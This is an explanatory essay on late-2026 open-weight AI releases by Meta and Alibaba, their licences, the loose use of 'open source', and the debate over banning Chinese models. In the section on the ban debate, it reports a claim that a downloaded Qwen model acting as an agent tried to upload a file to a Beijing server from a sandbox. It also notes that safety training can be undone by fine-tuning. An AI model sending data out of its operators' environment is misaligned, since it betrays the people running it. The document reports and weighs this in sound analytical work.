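Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes Meta's change of mind to a surge in the cost of running AI and to businesses wanting control of the models they used. Competition probably mattered too. Willison (2026) had written in April 2025 that good alternatives were making the Llama licence a liability, because its limits could be the deciding reason to choose another model.

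Muse Glimmer has no such limits. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets companies of any size, in Europe or the United States, sell access to it without asking Meta. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean Apache 2.0 license" as an improvement on Llama's. Meta also compressed the model to less than 20 gigabytes, so it runs on a computer with one consumer graphics card.

Outsiders would still struggle to rebuild Muse Glimmer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained it on data generated by its proprietary Muse Spark models. Repeating the training would require either that data or access to the larger model, and in August Meta controlled both.

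### Which version Meta opened

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, promised in August that Muse Spark 1.2 would have an open-weight version. Meta released it on 15 October, 71 days after launching 1.2. xAI had taken about a year to do the same with Grok 2.5.

*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta's team for the PyTorch programming library, says that Meta gave the model it launched in August more safety training before releasing the weights. The training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without the filters that a company puts around its own service. The downloadable model is therefore close to the August version of 1.2, though not identical. Extra safety training can change which requests a model refuses and how it words its answers, so a firm that tested 1.2 in August should repeat its tests on the downloaded copy.

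Meta has been careless about this kind of difference before. Fortune reports that it used specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to get higher benchmark scores than the downloadable version achieved. With Muse Spark Open, Meta at least disclosed that the model had received additional training.

By the time the weights came out, 1.2 was no longer Meta's newest model. The PyTorch post mentions a Muse Spark 1.3 built on the same base model (the model after the first long stage of training). Three days earlier, Meta had also launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, according to Riley (2026) in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary, and that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons.

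Meta therefore gave away a model that was still good and kept the better one to sell. Mistral and OpenAI had divided their models similarly. If Epoch AI's average gap of about four months still held in October, publishing Muse Spark 1.2 after little more than two months gave rivals a useful free model sooner than they would otherwise have had one, though they had to use it on Meta's terms.

### The Muse Model License

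Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence in one sentence, as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". The announcement does not specify which developers have to pay or ask permission, or whether that depends on revenue, users or line of business. A company therefore has to check the licence to find out whether it qualifies for free use before it builds anything.

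If the licence excludes some businesses from free use, it fails the Open Source Definition, as the Llama licences did, and would not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption.

Meta was not in the business of selling access to models when it wrote the Llama licences, but it is now. LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* (2026) lists Muse Wonder and Muse Spark as available to customers through the Meta Model API. A cloud firm that sells access to Muse Spark Open competes with that service, just as hosts of Kimi K3 compete with Moonshot, so Meta now has the same reason as Moonshot to want commercial conditions.

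Meta still let other companies host the model. Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI offered it on the first day, and people could also get the weights from the AI platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Moonshot had been asking those three cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3. Meta calls several of the smaller hosts "partners", which suggests it has agreements with them, but it mentions no payment in its announcement.

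Mixpeek, a company that sells search software, says the weights are "gated" on Hugging Face. People usually have to log in and accept the publisher's terms before downloading from a gated page, so Meta could argue, as with Llama, that they had agreed to a contract.

Meta presents the model as one people can run at home, on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Willison put the price of an older pair with that much memory at about $20,000. For most people, paying a host is still the practical choice, and the host's terms with Meta then determine what they can get and at what price.

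### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, three months after it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Developers can use the new model through Alibaba's API but can't download it. It also runs in Alibaba's own apps, including the coding tool Qoder.

Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, returning to its earlier practice after one exception, Qwen3.8-Max. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, writes "Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed", but this is true only of some earlier flagships. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, and had done the same for some older flagships, such as Qwen-72B in 2023 and Qwen3-235B, which was the flagship for a few months in 2025. It never published the weights of Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max or Qwen3.7-Max, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* called the August release a strategic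 shift.

Alibaba does not seem to have given a public reason. When it closed several models in the spring, press reports said it wanted more control and more direct income, and these motives probably still applied. It had also had three months to see whether large hosts would pay for Qwen3.8-Max under the licence's revenue condition. If few did, keeping the next model closed would be the simpler way to earn money from it, but no published figures show how many paid.

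Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, 40% less than it charged for the closed Qwen3.7-Max, which does not look like monopoly pricing. In July, Moonshot charged $3 and $15 for Kimi K3. Willison noticed that seven providers offered Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, most at the same price as Moonshot, so the freedom to host had not yet made the model cheap. Over time, other firms can undercut Moonshot if it charges too much, but nobody can undercut Alibaba on Qwen4-Max, so its customers depend on Alibaba choosing to keep the price low.

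Alibaba may have had little choice about the price, since the model was not clearly ahead of its competitors. Its own charts, as Stan reports them, give these scores on two tests of programming and computer use:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 75.7 | 48.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 74.2 | 59.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 (Moonshot) | not given | 67.2 |

Alibaba's other selling point was efficiency. On its internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67. A company that had installed Qwen3.8-Max on its own servers in August can't download this improvement. It would have to send its work to Alibaba or wait for someone to publish equally efficient weights.

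### Open-weight, open source and "open source"

Companies used the labels more carefully in the second half of 2026 than Meta had in the Llama years, though not consistently. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open uses "open-weight" throughout. The PyTorch post of the same day, also from Meta, uses "open weights" too but calls the model "a top open source choice for safety". Someone who read only the PyTorch post could reasonably conclude that the licence has no commercial limits.

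The press often used "open-weight" and "open source" as synonyms. Constellation Research called Glimmer "open-weight" and then said that Muse Spark 1.2 would "also go open source". This is nearly the reverse of what happened, since Glimmer has an open-source licence and Muse Spark Open has Meta's own. SiliconANGLE called Glimmer open source, which fits its licence, but also wrote that Meta's last open-source model had come out more than a year earlier. That must mean a Llama model, so news reports were still repeating Meta's claim that Llama was open source long after the OSI had rejected it.

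*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) uses "open source" in the headline and "open-weight" in the line below it. Moonshot had been stricter, consistently writing "open weight", as Willison noted with approval.

A few writers put "open source" in quotation marks to show their doubts. AINauten's *Meta Unveils 'Open Source' Version of Its Most Powerful A.I. Model*, on a site that summarises AI news, warns that open source at Meta usually means open weights plus licence clauses, without open training data. The warning is sensible, but it would have suited Muse Spark Open much better than the model the item covers, Muse Glimmer, which has no extra clauses and is far from Meta's most powerful model.

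Writers who relied on a company's reputation were therefore likely to be wrong. They were too suspicious of Glimmer because of Llama, and too trusting of Qwen4-Max because of Qwen's many Apache-licensed models.

The label "modified MIT" is no more reliable. Mistral used it in December 2025 for Devstral 2, a coding model with 123 billion weights, but added a much stricter condition than Moonshot had for Kimi K2. Under Mistral's licence, a person has no rights if their company or employer had worldwide revenue above $20 million in the previous month. Read literally, this stops an engineer at a large car maker from using the model for a hobby project at home. Mistral released the smaller model alongside it under plain Apache 2.0.

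### The argument over banning Chinese models

Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model to date. Feng reported the next day that the release had set off heated debate in Silicon Valley over bans on Chinese models, and that the growing use of these models abroad worried Washington. American developers could download Kimi K3, and American hosts soon sold access to it.

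Part of the worry was about hardware. Moonshot did not disclose which chips it used to train Kimi K3. Alibaba's cloud business said its Zhenwu chips could run the model, and a computing platform built on Huawei's Ascend chips had also added support for it. Customers outside the United States could therefore run a strong Chinese model on Chinese hardware. An American ban would not have prevented this, since it would have applied mainly to American users and the companies that serve them.

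A ban would also have been much easier to enforce against American hosts than against private users. Regulators could find hosts as easily as Moonshot can, but they would have little chance of finding a programmer who had already copied the 1.56 terabytes of files to a private server. Moonshot's licence would not protect hosts either, because the owner's permission cannot override the law.

The strongest security worry about Chinese weights is that a model might act against the people who run it. Supporters of open weights have a good answer to the simpler fear that data will go to China, because a bank that uses Qwen4-Max sends its text to Alibaba, but a bank that runs a downloaded Qwen model on its own servers does not.

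That answer is weaker for agents, which can use the internet as they work. Stan reports that in October Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said Alibaba's downloadable Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing while running in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Cohere sells competing models to businesses, and one attempt does not show that Alibaba intended it. The model might have picked up the address from example code in its training data. But a user who gives an agent internet access would have the same problem whatever the cause. Blocking connections to unknown servers would deal with this risk without a ban, and is a sensible precaution with American models too.

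The worry about misuse applies to weights from any country, since users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. To address this, Meta trained Muse Spark Open to resist misuse and tested it against the company's own framework for the most severe risks. Meta reported that the model met the thresholds for release, but published the weights before the full evaluation report.

It is unclear how long the model's safety training would last if someone tried to remove it. The PyTorch post that praises the model's safety also explains that developers can tune it to their needs with Meta's own training software. Honest developers need this, and it is one of the main reasons for publishing weights, but the same kind of software could be used to undo the safety training. Meta's measures probably stop casual misuse but do much less against a determined group with money for computers.

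To make Qwen4-Max safer, Alibaba removed training data that would have improved its skill at attacking computer systems, kept data on finding and fixing flaws, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Removing the attack data would be particularly useful in an open-weight model, because teaching a model a skill it never learned is harder than removing its refusals. But nobody can download Qwen4-Max, so Alibaba could also have watched for attackers and cut them off.

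Zuckerberg joined the American argument on 10 August with a long essay published alongside Muse Glimmer. According to SiliconANGLE, he called on the US government to reduce regulatory obstacles to developing open models and discussed the risks of AI at length. Rules that restricted all open weights would have hurt Meta, while a ban on Chinese ones alone would have removed its strongest competitors in that market. Meta claimed to have the most capable US open-weight model, rather than the most capable overall, which suggests that it did not think it was ahead of the Chinese models.

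A ban would have hurt American developers more in July than in October, because they then had no American open-weight model as strong as Muse Spark Open. By October they had one, but developers who don't qualify for Meta's free terms would have exchanged a Chinese company's conditions for an American one's.

### What people can download in early December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic still sell their best models only through APIs and their own products. Meta and Alibaba do the same with their newest flagships, but both also have strong downloadable models. The table lists the leading downloadable models covered so far, with some smaller ones for comparison.

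| Model | Licence | Main limit on commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Custom | Groups above $20 million a year that sell access to models need an agreement |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Custom | Groups above $50 million a year that sell hosted inference or AI work assistants need a licence |
| Muse Spark Open | Custom | Free for "many developers", with commercial terms for others |
| MiniMax M3 | Custom | Products above $20 million a year need permission |
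| Devstral 2 | Custom | Companies above $20 million a month have no rights |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | None |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Muse Glimmer, Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | None |

A large cloud company that wants to host a strong model without negotiating would probably start with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A manufacturer choosing a model for its own staff has more options, because the conditions on Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max do not affect internal use. In August those two were close to the best closed models on at least one leaderboard, where people compare websites built by AI. Kimi K3 had 1,675 points and Qwen3.8-Max 1,667, against 1,686 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

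Size limits the choice for people who want to run a model themselves. Kimi K3's files would not fit in the memory of the two Mac Studios that can hold Muse Spark Open. Most home users will need a smaller model such as Glimmer or Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released four days after Glimmer. In August, DeepLearning.AI judged the Qwen model easily the most capable that could run on a consumer machine. Glimmer and the Qwen model both have Apache licences, so hobbyists can use some of the best models that fit on their computers without reading any company's special terms.
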